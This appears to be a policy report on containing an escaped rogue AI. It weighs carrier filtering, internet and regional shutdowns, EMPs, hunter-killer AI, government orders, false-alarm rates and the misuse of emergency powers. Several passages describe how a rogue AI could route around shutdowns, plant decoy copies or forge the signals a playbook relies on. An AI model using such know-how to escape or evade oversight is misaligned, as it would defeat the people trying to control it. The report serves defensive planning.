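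The technology is not ready either. Existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in all those chips. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring or restricting AI through hardware mechanisms as "low" in readiness, their category for technology that lacks even working prototypes or has important parts still undefined. They give the same rating to locking models to particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting computing at the data center all get a "high" rating, meaning they face no technological obstacle. Governments that want better containment in the next year or two should probably start with an accurate register of where the chips are and whom to call at each site.

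### Carriers

Carriers can filter traffic, refusing to carry data to or from particular addresses. This is useful when the owner of a server can't be found or won't act. If every network that connects the server to the internet applies the same filter, the AI keeps running but loses contact with its targets and its other copies. Several customers may share an address, so a filter aimed at one can disconnect the rest.

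Carriers can normally lift filters easily, but a network fault can persist after the decision that caused it is reversed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a major outage in 2020 in which a provider's network did not act on neighbouring networks' instructions to withdraw routes. A playbook that relies on carriers should therefore require them to rehearse removing filters as well as applying them.

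Regional disconnection is the same idea on a much larger scale. Vermeer thinks the US government might isolate the United States from the rest of the world if it could make all the largest American carriers withdraw their routes. An AI with copies on both sides would have more trouble coordinating them and might not be able to send new ones across, but each copy could still do harm on its own side. People would also lose services that depend on foreign networks. Vermeer notes that many functions now rely on the internet, including finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of factories and utilities.

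### Why the internet has no off switch

In a study RAND published in November 2025, Vermeer examined three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat: shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse, and using other AI tools. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centers, so his pessimism about the three global options doesn't apply to those measures.

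Shutting down the internet could mean attacking its routing, its domain name system or its physical connections. Control of each is spread across many organizations, and a sophisticated program doesn't strictly need any one of them.

**Routing.** The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks. If all the largest carriers, which form its backbone, withdrew their routing announcements at the same time, nearly all of it would become unreachable. But no one has published a list of these carriers, and most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect such a large withdrawal and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled.

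Shutting down the **domain name system** would hurt people far more than an AI that had stored the numeric addresses it needed. The system looks like the easiest target for Washington because nine of the twelve organizations that operate the 13 root servers at the top of the directory have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines keep local records of the data they provide. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would still work until those records expired, after about a day.

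**Exchange points and cables.** Physical disconnection would be harder to evade, but there are very many connections. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points. Submarine cables carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025. Closing the few exchanges that handle a disproportionate share of the world's traffic would cause severe disruption and might cut off some regions entirely, but satellites, connections within countries and the private links of large content companies would remain. A complete disconnection would require nearly all governments to agree and thousands of people to act at hundreds of sites. Vermeer judges that nobody could finish it soon enough to be useful.

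Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Responders would still have to find and delete copies in many countries, without using the internet to communicate. This may be the most practical objection for a playbook, because the plan depends on phone calls, shared evidence and orders that cross borders.

### Electromagnetic pulses and hunter-killer AI

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. One country could affect a very large area this way without anybody's help. But ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, by about tenfold in a windowless building with metal siding, and large computing sites may be better shielded than the homes and hospitals around them. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Other nuclear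 powers would have trouble telling such an attack from the start of a war, and the damage to power grids might hurt people's ability to fight the AI more than it hurt the AI. He suggests that responders who know which sites to hit could cut the power instead.

Hunter-killer AI would spread from machine to machine, finding and deleting copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", simpler self-copying programs that would use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. He thinks tools like these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter-killer would need enough independence to beat an adaptable opponent and enough restraint to stay under human control, and building one with both may be impossible. One advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power.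 But if the hunter-killer also escaped control, responders would face a second rogue AI that was good at breaking into computers.

Vermeer concludes that coordination and planning before a crisis are essential. With arrangements in place, partners could respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels, causing less collateral damage than any global measure would. He also concludes that prevention is paramount because good tools are lacking. His argument for planning rests on reasoning about how the systems work, since nobody has tried any of these measures against an AI. The limits on shutting down the internet are well grounded, because they follow from how many parties run it. How easily an AI could route around the damage is much less certain.

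### Orders from governments

A government can quickly order companies to do what they might not do voluntarily. The US government did this to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, although no AI had escaped. The Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed letter", a directive telling a particular firm that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter covered two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

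The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Late that evening, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A letter to one company therefore took a product with hundreds of millions of users offline worldwide, including for American customers, whom the order did not target.

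Restoring access took much longer. *Fable's return and fallout* says the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to selected government organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30 after the company added new safeguards. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and customers of the big cloud companies regained access soon after. The controls were technically easy to reverse, but they lasted 19 days because the two sides had to negotiate the terms for ending them.

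The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, but weak evidence about rogue AI, because Anthropic controlled each server involved or had a contract with whoever did. In the three-country case, a developer who received the same letter would have nothing to switch off.

In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, uses the episode to argue for a government power designed for AI emergencies. He objects that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that let them choose only between doing nothing and forcing a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. In July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary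 of homeland security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu describes the shutdown as a last resort.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with a one-off maximum of $20,000 in the old communications law. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the trigger as a system that *can* cause catastrophic harm, whereas Tom's Hardware describes it as a deployed model that *causes* it. Under the second reading, officials would have to wait for the harm to occur before acting.

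The House has not passed the bill. If it became law, it would give the United States a graduated, pre-authorized measure for models that a developer still controls. Its duties fall on developers, so it would add little in the three-country case, where a cloud company in each country has the means to act. A comparable law for cloud companies could require them to be able to isolate a customer's servers at any hour, and could protect the companies from lawsuits for obeying a valid order.

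### Force

If a government refused to act on a dangerous server, another could sabotage the server or bomb the building. Barnett and colleagues summarize a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from developing destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage. This strategy is poorly suited to containing an escaped AI. A threat can persuade a government to stop a project it is running, but the country hosting an escaped AI may never have wanted it there and may not know where it is.

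Finding the right target would also be difficult. *If Anyone Builds It* says governments could locate most large data centers, which are visible to satellites and need as much electricity as a small city. But a copy of the AI could run at a much smaller site, so the sites that are easiest to find and strike may not be the ones running copies. Vermeer excluded strikes on power and computing infrastructure from his study because, after a brief look, he thought they would be hard to carry out globally.

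An attack on a single building might destroy the copies inside, but it might also kill the staff. Responders might also lose evidence and the host country's help, as they might if they deleted the copies remotely. A playbook could sensibly require a fresh decision by heads of government before any use of force, so that no one mistakes a containment plan for advance permission to attack.

### What the three countries could authorize today

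France, Canada and China could pre-authorize several measures with existing technology, although each might need to change its laws or its companies' contracts:

- The developer revokes credentials and helps the cloud companies recognize other copies.
- The cloud companies suspend the accounts, isolate the servers and preserve the disks.
- For a few days, cloud companies in all three countries check the identity of any new customer who wants a large amount of AI computing.
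- If a server's owner doesn't respond, carriers filter its addresses for a fixed number of hours.
- Each government orders companies on its own soil to take these steps and search for more copies, and shares the results.

These measures affect few people and don't require anyone to know who started the copies. The identity checks are the most likely to annoy honest customers, but they are worth including because without them the holder of a suspended account might quickly open another.

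Isolating a whole data center needs more preparation. Somebody would have to find out which hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on the site, arrange backup for them, and test how long a restart takes. The three governments could then authorize isolation in advance for sites that had done this work, and require a new decision for all others. They could also plan and rehearse disconnecting a region, but the effects are too broad and uncertain for them to approve it before anyone has seen the incident. Licensed chips could be added to the list if they become standard equipment. Global internet shutdowns, electromagnetic pulses and hunter-killer AI should not be on it.

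Now suppose the French and Canadian companies isolate their copies within an hour, while the Chinese company doesn't answer and Beijing hasn't decided what to do. Under the plan, French and Canadian carriers could filter traffic from the Chinese servers without touching anything in China or blocking traffic from the rest of the country. The remaining copy would lose its direct path to French and Canadian networks. It could still reach them through a rented server in a fourth country, so France and Canada would need that country's cloud companies and carriers to act as well.

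## False alarms and the cost of mistaken containment

The French and Canadian carriers in that example might be blocking traffic because of a mistake. The suspicious copy in China might be an ordinary program that a scanner misidentified, in which case anyone sharing its network address would have lost service needlessly. A playbook that allows action before confirmation will sometimes lead to mistakes like these. Whoever writes it needs some idea of how often they would happen and how much harm each would do.

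### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example in the three-country case | What containment would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | A scanner mistakes a similar, lawful model for the frontier model | Nothing |
| A real incident with a human cause | Thieves are running stolen copies | It may stop the thieves, but officials may prepare for the wrong opponent |
| A real but harmless AI fault | A bug starts extra copies, which sit idle | It stops copies that were doing no harm |
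| A staged alarm | Someone plants copies or forges logs | Whatever disruption the stager wanted |

Mistaking thieves for a rogue AI matters little if the response is to suspend their accounts, but it matters a great deal if governments start mobilizing, because participants in RAND's exercises wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they faced a rogue AI, terrorists or China.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, list four alarms from the American missile warning system between January 1979 and June 1980 that were serious enough to bring in senior officials. Simulated data caused one and a faulty chip caused another, so there was nothing to detect. In the other two, the sensors detected real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit, and four missiles that the Soviet Union launched to train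 its troops.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose AI companies monitor 10 million agent runs a day and one run a year involves a real rogue AI. Suppose also that their monitor always catches the real case and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of harmless runs. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 365,000 a year, so only about one alarm in 365,000 would be real.

The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a real case than a harmless one. Here the monitor is 10,000 times more likely to flag a real case, but harmless runs outnumber real cases by 3.65 billion to one, so there would be about 365,000 false alarms for every real one.

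A second signal helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that a harmless run that triggers the first monitor is no more likely than any other harmless run to trigger the second. It helps very little if the same harmless runs trigger both. The table assumes that every signal detects the real case.

| Signals required before an alarm counts | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
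| One monitor | 365,000 | 1 in 365,000 |
| Two monitors, the second repeating half of the first one's mistakes | About 182,500 | 1 in 182,500 |
| Two independent monitors, each wrong once in 10,000 harmless runs | About 37 | 1 in 37 |
| Those two and a third independent signal, wrong once in 100 | About 0.4 | 73 percent |

Under the invented costs used earlier for the action threshold, an alarm from one monitor would not justify even suspending an account. Alarms from two independent monitors would justify isolating a data center for a day, and all three signals together would justify the large shutdown. As with the two-key design, requiring agreement means missing some real emergencies. If each signal independently caught 90 percent of real cases, all three would agree in only 73 percent of them.

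The invented error rate is close to a real alert rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most about 0.01 percent of runs, or roughly seven alerts a day, which a small team can review. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but this comparison can't identify cases that both missed.

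In the three-country case, three cloud companies report finding copies, but if they all used the same scanner, the same error might explain all three reports. Different kinds of evidence would confirm the finding better, such as the developer's examination of the files, a carrier's record of where the server's traffic goes, and electricity meter readings that show whether the building's chips are in heavy use.

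### What stopped the nuclear false alarms

The missile warning system used the same principle. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and radar tracked the missile itself, so a fault or reflection that caused a false alarm in one would probably not affect the other.

On November 9, 1979, test software fed data simulating a Soviet attack into the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the same attack appeared on screens at the bomber command's headquarters and the Pentagon. The three sets of screens matched only because they were showing the same false data. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard.

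A check with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, stopped the alarm. Tensions with Moscow were also low, so officers were skeptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former defense secretary Robert Gates describes a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and was a minute from calling President Jimmy Carter when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have linked the call to the wrong incident.

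On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He did not report the launches to his superiors, which the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) describes as a breach of his instructions.

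A report from Petrov might not have led to war. According to RFE/RL, Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that nobody could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. If so, Petrov was one safeguard among several. Either way, people had time to compare the alarm with other evidence. If software had launched missiles whenever a warning display showed an attack, the 1979 test data could have started a nuclear war.

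The Soviet Union later came closer to removing that pause. Its Perimeter system could launch a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear bombs were exploding and nobody could reach the leadership. A few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step in the launch. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy that so few people, with so much automation, controlled the launch orders.

Some American responses followed fixed rules and were harder to stop. On June 3, 1980, the faulty chip put random 2s into a message that should have contained only zeros, and screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon concluded the data were false, partly because different command posts were showing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a higher-level conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the rules for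 such a conference also required the Pacific command's emergency plane to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed nothing was wrong. A containment playbook could fail in the same way if raising the alert level just to get the right people on a call also started disconnecting servers.

These cases support requiring a human check before any measure that officials can't undo. They are weaker evidence against automatic measures that are easy to reverse, since starting a bomber's engines did little harm. A rogue AI may also spread while officials check whether an alarm is real, a risk that missile defense officers don't face because waiting doesn't make an attack larger.

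Copying Petrov's reasoning would also be risky. He had a fairly good idea of what an American attack would look like, but nobody knows what a rogue AI's first move would look like, and people might see only a small, odd incident.

### What disconnection costs

Nobody has disconnected a country from the internet to contain an AI, so the closest cost estimates are for shutdowns that governments imposed for other reasons, mostly political.

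Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion that year. The company, which campaigns against shutdowns and reviews services for getting around internet blocks, used a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks. Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* calls the calculator's results rough estimates. The total includes bans on single social media platforms, and the method counts those bans against all internet users, even those who never used the platform, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. The number of shutdowns also depends on how they are defined. The carrier Vodafone cites a count of at least 313 in 52 countries for the same year.

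Iran's shutdown of 2026 is closer to what regional containment might look like. From February 28, traffic across the border stayed below 1 percent of its normal level for nearly all of the next 52 days. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) estimates the direct cost with a simple formula:

daily cost = daily GDP × digital economy's share of GDP

Iran's GDP is about $1.02 billion a day and the digital share is about 4 percent, so multiplying the two puts the loss from an internet shutdown at roughly $40 million a day. This estimate counts all digital output as lost, although some digital businesses kept their access, and it leaves out losses in the rest of the economy.

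Other Iranian estimates range from about 1 to 8 percent of the country's daily output. A deputy minister put direct losses from internet disruptions at $14.1 million a day, according to Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*. An official at the Chamber of Commerce estimated $30–40 million a day in direct losses, or $70–80 million including indirect losses, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*.

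The Internet Society (2025) uses a statistical method that gives much lower figures. It first predicts shutdowns from elections, conflicts and earlier shutdowns, then estimates their effect on a country's economy. In its worked example, India loses about $83 million over ten days, or $8 million a day. If India's digital economy were also 4 percent of GDP, ASL19's formula applied to the same GDP figure would give about $1.1 billion a day, more than 130 times as much. The Internet Society also estimates that a day without internet would cost Italy nearly $5 million, which seems low for such a large economy.

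Because these methods differ so much, officials shouldn't rely on a single national figure when deciding whether to disconnect a region. They could learn more by asking which hospitals, payment systems and power companies depend on each link, and how long each could manage without it.

A hospital without a network may lose access to patients' records and test results, and ambulance crews may not know which emergency rooms have space. A single faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. Payments fail if either side is offline. The spokesman for Iran's Guilds Chamber made this point about the government's plan to reconnect selected businesses, since a shop with internet access gains little if its customers have none. Similarly, exempting hospitals from a containment order would not fully protect them if their laboratories and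 drug suppliers lost service.

Power cuts would be even more dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that widespread power loss could directly affect life-support equipment, and that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe. Utilities use networks to control their equipment, and networks need electricity, so losing either power or networks could make the other harder to restore.

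### Why longer and wider shutdowns can cost much more

ASL19's formula and the Internet Society's both multiply a daily loss by the number of days, so they count the same loss for the tenth day as for the first, although there are good reasons to think the tenth often does more harm.

Many organizations have reserves that protect them from short disruptions. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can manage a two-day power cut, but a third day would be deadly. A small firm with two weeks of cash can survive a one-week shutdown but may fail during a three-week one. ASL19 expects long internet shutdowns in Iran to force more small and medium businesses to close permanently, even after access returns.

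The harm from mistaken containment can grow faster than the number of sites isolated. Suppose ten data centers share a region's work and each normally runs at 80 percent of its capacity. If officials isolate two, the other eight can carry the whole load by running at full capacity. If they isolate four, a quarter of the work cannot be done. In practice some work would fail even in the first case, because not every program can move to another site.

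The daily cost does not always rise, because people adapt. Top10VPN stops counting a social media ban after a year, assuming that users have moved to other platforms by then. But adaptation does little to help a patient on a ventilator or a firm that has already closed.

Very short, narrow measures avoid most of these problems. Several governments cut the internet for a few hours during school exams to prevent cheating. These shutdowns were almost as common in 2025 as those meant to control information, yet together they cost a little over $140 million. Jordan disrupted only messaging apps, on a few cell towers near exam centers, for at most 90 minutes at a time. The effect was too small for Top10VPN to include. A containment measure aimed at a few servers would have a similar advantage.

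Restoring the connection doesn't revive patients who died, reopen bankrupt firms or bring back skilled workers who emigrated. Investors may also stay away from a country whose network they no longer trust, a loss the Internet Society considers impossible to quantify. Officials who estimate the harm from a mistaken shutdown by assuming they can end it in a day should not count these losses as recoverable.

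### Staged alarms

An automatic trigger gives power to anyone who can set it off. A criminal might stage an alarm to extort a cloud company, and a state might do it to black out a rival's data centers or make two rivals blame each other. A rogue AI might plant easily detected decoy copies of itself in one country while spreading in another.

Independent signals are less reliable when someone is trying to cause a false alarm. The 73 percent figure in the table applies only if the three signals go wrong by accident. Someone who knew which three signals the playbook required could try to forge them all, and the chance of the signals agreeing would then no longer depend on their ordinary error rates. Responders should prefer evidence that a single intruder could not easily control, and could keep some of their checks secret.

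Governments may have trouble doing this alone. Participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran noted that the US government has limited ability to observe an AI's behavior and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. An intruder in those networks could falsify the information before it reached the government.

One country's response could also mislead another. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and start one of their own. An official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. In the three-country case, France might isolate a data center because of a forged log, and Canada, which had received the same log, might treat France's decision as confirmation. Each government should therefore tell the others what it did and what evidence it acted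 on.

Accidental false alarms can hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers who recognized the false data in June 1980, but noticed an air of confusion afterward. They asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the error.

### Alarm fatigue and the fear of being wrong

If each of the 1,000 daily alarms in the invented example took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 21 people a full eight-hour shift. After a year, they would have learned to assume that every alarm was false. This is alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or carelessly because earlier alarms were false.

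In June 1980, US defense secretary Harold Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause a real one to be ignored, and he promised President Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that he would prevent this. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had already complained about the false alarm of November 1979, saying of such alarms that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

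Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the work of checking alarms but also miss more real cases. NORAD instead kept its sensors sensitive and filtered their reports in stages. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats. They brought in more senior people only four times and never held the final kind of conference, which would have included the president. This spared leaders thousands of distractions, although the duty officers still had to stay alert.

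Repairing the causes of false alarms also helps, but it does not prevent all of them. An automatic fix that NORAD installed after June 3 did not prevent the same fault from recurring three days later. NORAD later changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a report of an attack. In 1985, GAO, Congress's auditor, found that false events were still occurring.

Mistaken containment can also make the next attempt less effective. After Iran's three-week shutdown in January 2026, demand for tools that bypass internet blocks averaged 427 percent above normal as people prepared for another shutdown, according to Fox News. If companies and citizens respond to mistaken containment orders by setting up hidden connections, a rogue AI might be able to use them too.

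Officials who have been blamed for one false alarm may also hesitate too long over the next. Everyone can see the damage from a needless shutdown, but it may take months to establish what acting earlier would have saved. Suppose that after a costly mistake, officials insist on a 50 percent probability of danger before ordering the $50 billion shutdown in the earlier example, instead of the 11 percent that justified it. At 30 percent they would wait, which would cost $85 billion more on average than acting.

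Gruetzemacher suggests reducing the harm from mistaken containment by preparing food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power in advance. Leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable. If such preparations cut the cost of a shutdown from $50 billion to $10 billion without making it less effective, officials could justify acting when the probability that the alarm is real is about 2.4 percent, instead of 11 percent.

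## How governments could misuse AI emergency powers

Preparations that make a shutdown less harmful also make it easier for a government to order one for the wrong reasons. A government facing protests before an election, for example, could announce that a rogue AI was spreading through the capital's networks, disconnect the city, and refuse to publish any evidence.

As an argument, the worry has five steps:

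1. Governments already cut off the internet for political ends, and often say they are protecting security.
2. The evidence for a rogue AI would be technical and partly secret, so few people could check it.
3. Tools built to cut off an AI could also cut off people.
4. Emergency measures tend to last longer than emergencies.
5. A playbook would therefore lead to shutdowns that would not otherwise happen, or make them wider or longer.

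The four steps alone don't establish the conclusion, which also depends on how much governments need a new excuse and whether a playbook would restrict them more than it would help them.

### Shutdowns in the name of security

Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, including 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India. The total was up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. They wrote their report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, for the digital rights group Access Now and #KeepItOn, a coalition that campaigns against shutdowns. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, observes that shutdowns were once rare but have become a routine response to politically sensitive periods.

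| Setting | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Some shutdowns belong in two rows, since six of the 12 during elections also coincided with protests.

The total is a rough guide. It includes cases that few people would call repression, such as the 14 hours in January 2025 when TikTok was unavailable in the United States, and Lithuania's blocking of two Russian social networks under EU sanctions. But it probably leaves out many disruptions in Russia, where the coalition's partners report hundreds or thousands that the coalition is still verifying.

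Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 percent of the shutdowns during protests. When they did, they said they were protecting national security or public safety, although most of these protests were against the government or led by opposition parties.

Of the official reasons governments have given for internet shutdowns, Iran's comes closest to a rogue AI. During its war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities cut nearly the whole country off from the internet for five days, and a government spokesperson called this a response to Israeli cyberattacks. The explanation was at least plausible in wartime. In January 2026 they imposed another nationwide blackout, this time in response to mass protests. By February 12, a rights group based in the United States had confirmed 7,002 killings in the unrest.

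Russian authorities have justified most of their mobile internet shutdowns since May 2025 as a defense against Ukrainian drones. The danger was real, but Rosson and Anthonio object that drones do not strictly need mobile internet and that many of the shutdowns were in areas without drone attacks.

Papua New Guinea's case is the most worrying for playbook drafters. In 2024 the country amended its national security law to give the government sweeping powers over digital communications, in the name of fighting terrorism and cybercrime. In March 2025 the police minister used the law to block Facebook for two days, citing misinformation and pornography. At the time, the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case. Critics suspected that the block was a test for future shutdowns.

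Courts and international bodies have mostly condemned internet shutdowns. In 2025 the Court of Justice of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that shutdowns in Senegal were unlawful. It was the court's fourth shutdown case since 2020. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights expressed concern about a five-day blackout during Tanzania's election in October 2025, when police were violently suppressing protests. Uganda disrupted the internet during its own election less than three months later, and the commission condemned that too. In January 2026 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, warned that governments were increasingly cutting access during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026). The International Criminal Court has recognized a link between shutdowns and crimes against humanity. Victims and lawyers can cite these responses, but the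 Ugandan case suggests that they do little to deter a determined government.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

On October 23, 2025, much of Cameroon lost internet service for 17 hours while officials were counting votes and protesters were in the streets. The Central African Republic, which receives traffic through Cameroon, had a 15-hour disruption. Two carriers blamed a problem at the station where a submarine cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio suspect that someone tampered with the cable, because service came back fairly quickly. An ordinary customer could not have told whether the cause was a fault or tampering.

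A claim about a rogue AI would be harder to check than a claim about a cable, because officials would classify some of the evidence and the developer would want to protect its model and security methods. Even the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in had to accept that OpenAI could redact non-public information.

Secrecy is less of a problem when an incident crosses borders. In the three-country case, the developer, three cloud companies and several carriers would each hold part of the evidence. If a government reported a rogue AI spreading through its capital, and no developer, cloud company or foreign authority could find any trace of it, other governments would have good reason to doubt the report. The danger of misuse is greater where a government controls the companies that hold the evidence or can order them to keep quiet.

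### Tools that work on people too

Containment measures differ a lot in how useful they would be for repression.

| Containment measure | Possible misuse | Overlap with political shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending cloud accounts | Taking an opposition newspaper offline | Small, because it affects one customer at a time |
| Identity checks on customers who rent a lot of AI computing | Finding out who runs an independent service | Small, if the checks cover only large customers |
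| Filtering network addresses | Blocking news sites and messaging services | Large, because the technique is the same |
| Disconnecting a region | Hiding a violent crackdown | Almost complete |
| Shutdown switches in robots and vehicles | Disabling the property of critics | None yet, because the power would be largely new |

A frontier model needs data center chips, so containing one would not obviously require blocking mobile phones or messaging apps, which are common targets of political shutdowns. In 2025 governments blocked Facebook 31 times and WhatsApp 27 times. A playbook could therefore exclude such services, and a government that blocked them anyway would have trouble claiming it was following the plan. The exclusion could not be absolute, because simpler self-copying agents might spread among consumer devices.

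Critics have most reason to fear the power to disconnect a region, and making it more effective would make it more dangerous. In 2025 Thai authorities cut off electricity, phone lines and internet service to parts of Myanmar near the border to stop online scam operations. The scammers switched to generators and Starlink satellite internet, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. A rogue AI might also find a satellite link, so officials would need a way to close those links to isolate a region completely. But satellites are often the last connection people have during a political shutdown. Governments and armed groups cut off satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024.

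Participants in two of RAND's four exercises raised concerns about civil rights and security. Smith and colleagues report that these concerns came up when participants considered what the United States could have done before the attack, such as putting shutdown switches in many kinds of networked products. A switch that officials can use in an emergency could also be used by a hacker or a later administration. Participants in all four exercises still wanted to be able to shut down dangerous systems selectively. A government that could do so would have less excuse for disconnecting everyone.

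### Emergencies that don't end

About a quarter of 2025's internet shutdowns, 75 in 33 countries, continued into 2026. Some block particular platforms, but others isolate whole communities. The island of Annobón in Equatorial Guinea has had no internet access since July 2024, when the government suppressed protests there. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year.

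People may also lack reliable internet access after a shutdown officially ends. In Ethiopia's Tigray region, access was disrupted for more than two years during a civil war, and people now face new restrictions. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* explains that damaged equipment, poor service and continuing controls can make it hard to tell whether access has really returned. A new government may also continue its predecessor's shutdowns. Syria still cuts off the internet nationwide during school exams, as it did under Bashar al-Assad.

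Most shutdowns end, and public pressure can help end them. In September 2025 Nepal banned 26 social media platforms that had not met new registration rules. The ban set off mass protests, and security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterward.

A rogue AI emergency could be harder to end than most others, because a lack of visible activity on a network is poor evidence that no copies of the AI remain. An official who wanted to keep a city offline could say for months that dormant copies might still be there, and the claim would be almost impossible to disprove.

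### What a playbook would change

If a government facing protests had signed an international playbook, its lawyers could cite the agreement in court. Its engineers would have equipment ready to isolate the capital's networks and would have practised using it. Carriers would have someone on call at night and a promise that they would not be sued for obeying.

Carriers in many countries already obey shutdown orders, so giving them legal immunity would save time more than it would overcome resistance. Six major carriers implemented shutdowns in Tripoli in May 2025 after protests against Libya's government. All of Venezuela's major internet providers complied with an order to block X. Immunity would matter more in a country where a carrier might otherwise refuse an unlawful order or ask a judge to review it. If the immunity covered every order that mentioned a rogue AI, the carrier would have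 less reason to check whether a rogue AI existed.

A playbook could also put obstacles in the government's way:

- **A narrow list of triggers.** Officials would have to identify the servers involved and show that copies of a model were running there without authorization. Misinformation, protests and ordinary cybercrime would not qualify.
- **A foreign co-signature.** Before disconnecting a region, the government would need experts from another country to agree that the evidence supported it.
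- **Published notice.** The government would have to announce what it had disconnected, on what grounds and until when, even if some of the evidence stayed secret.

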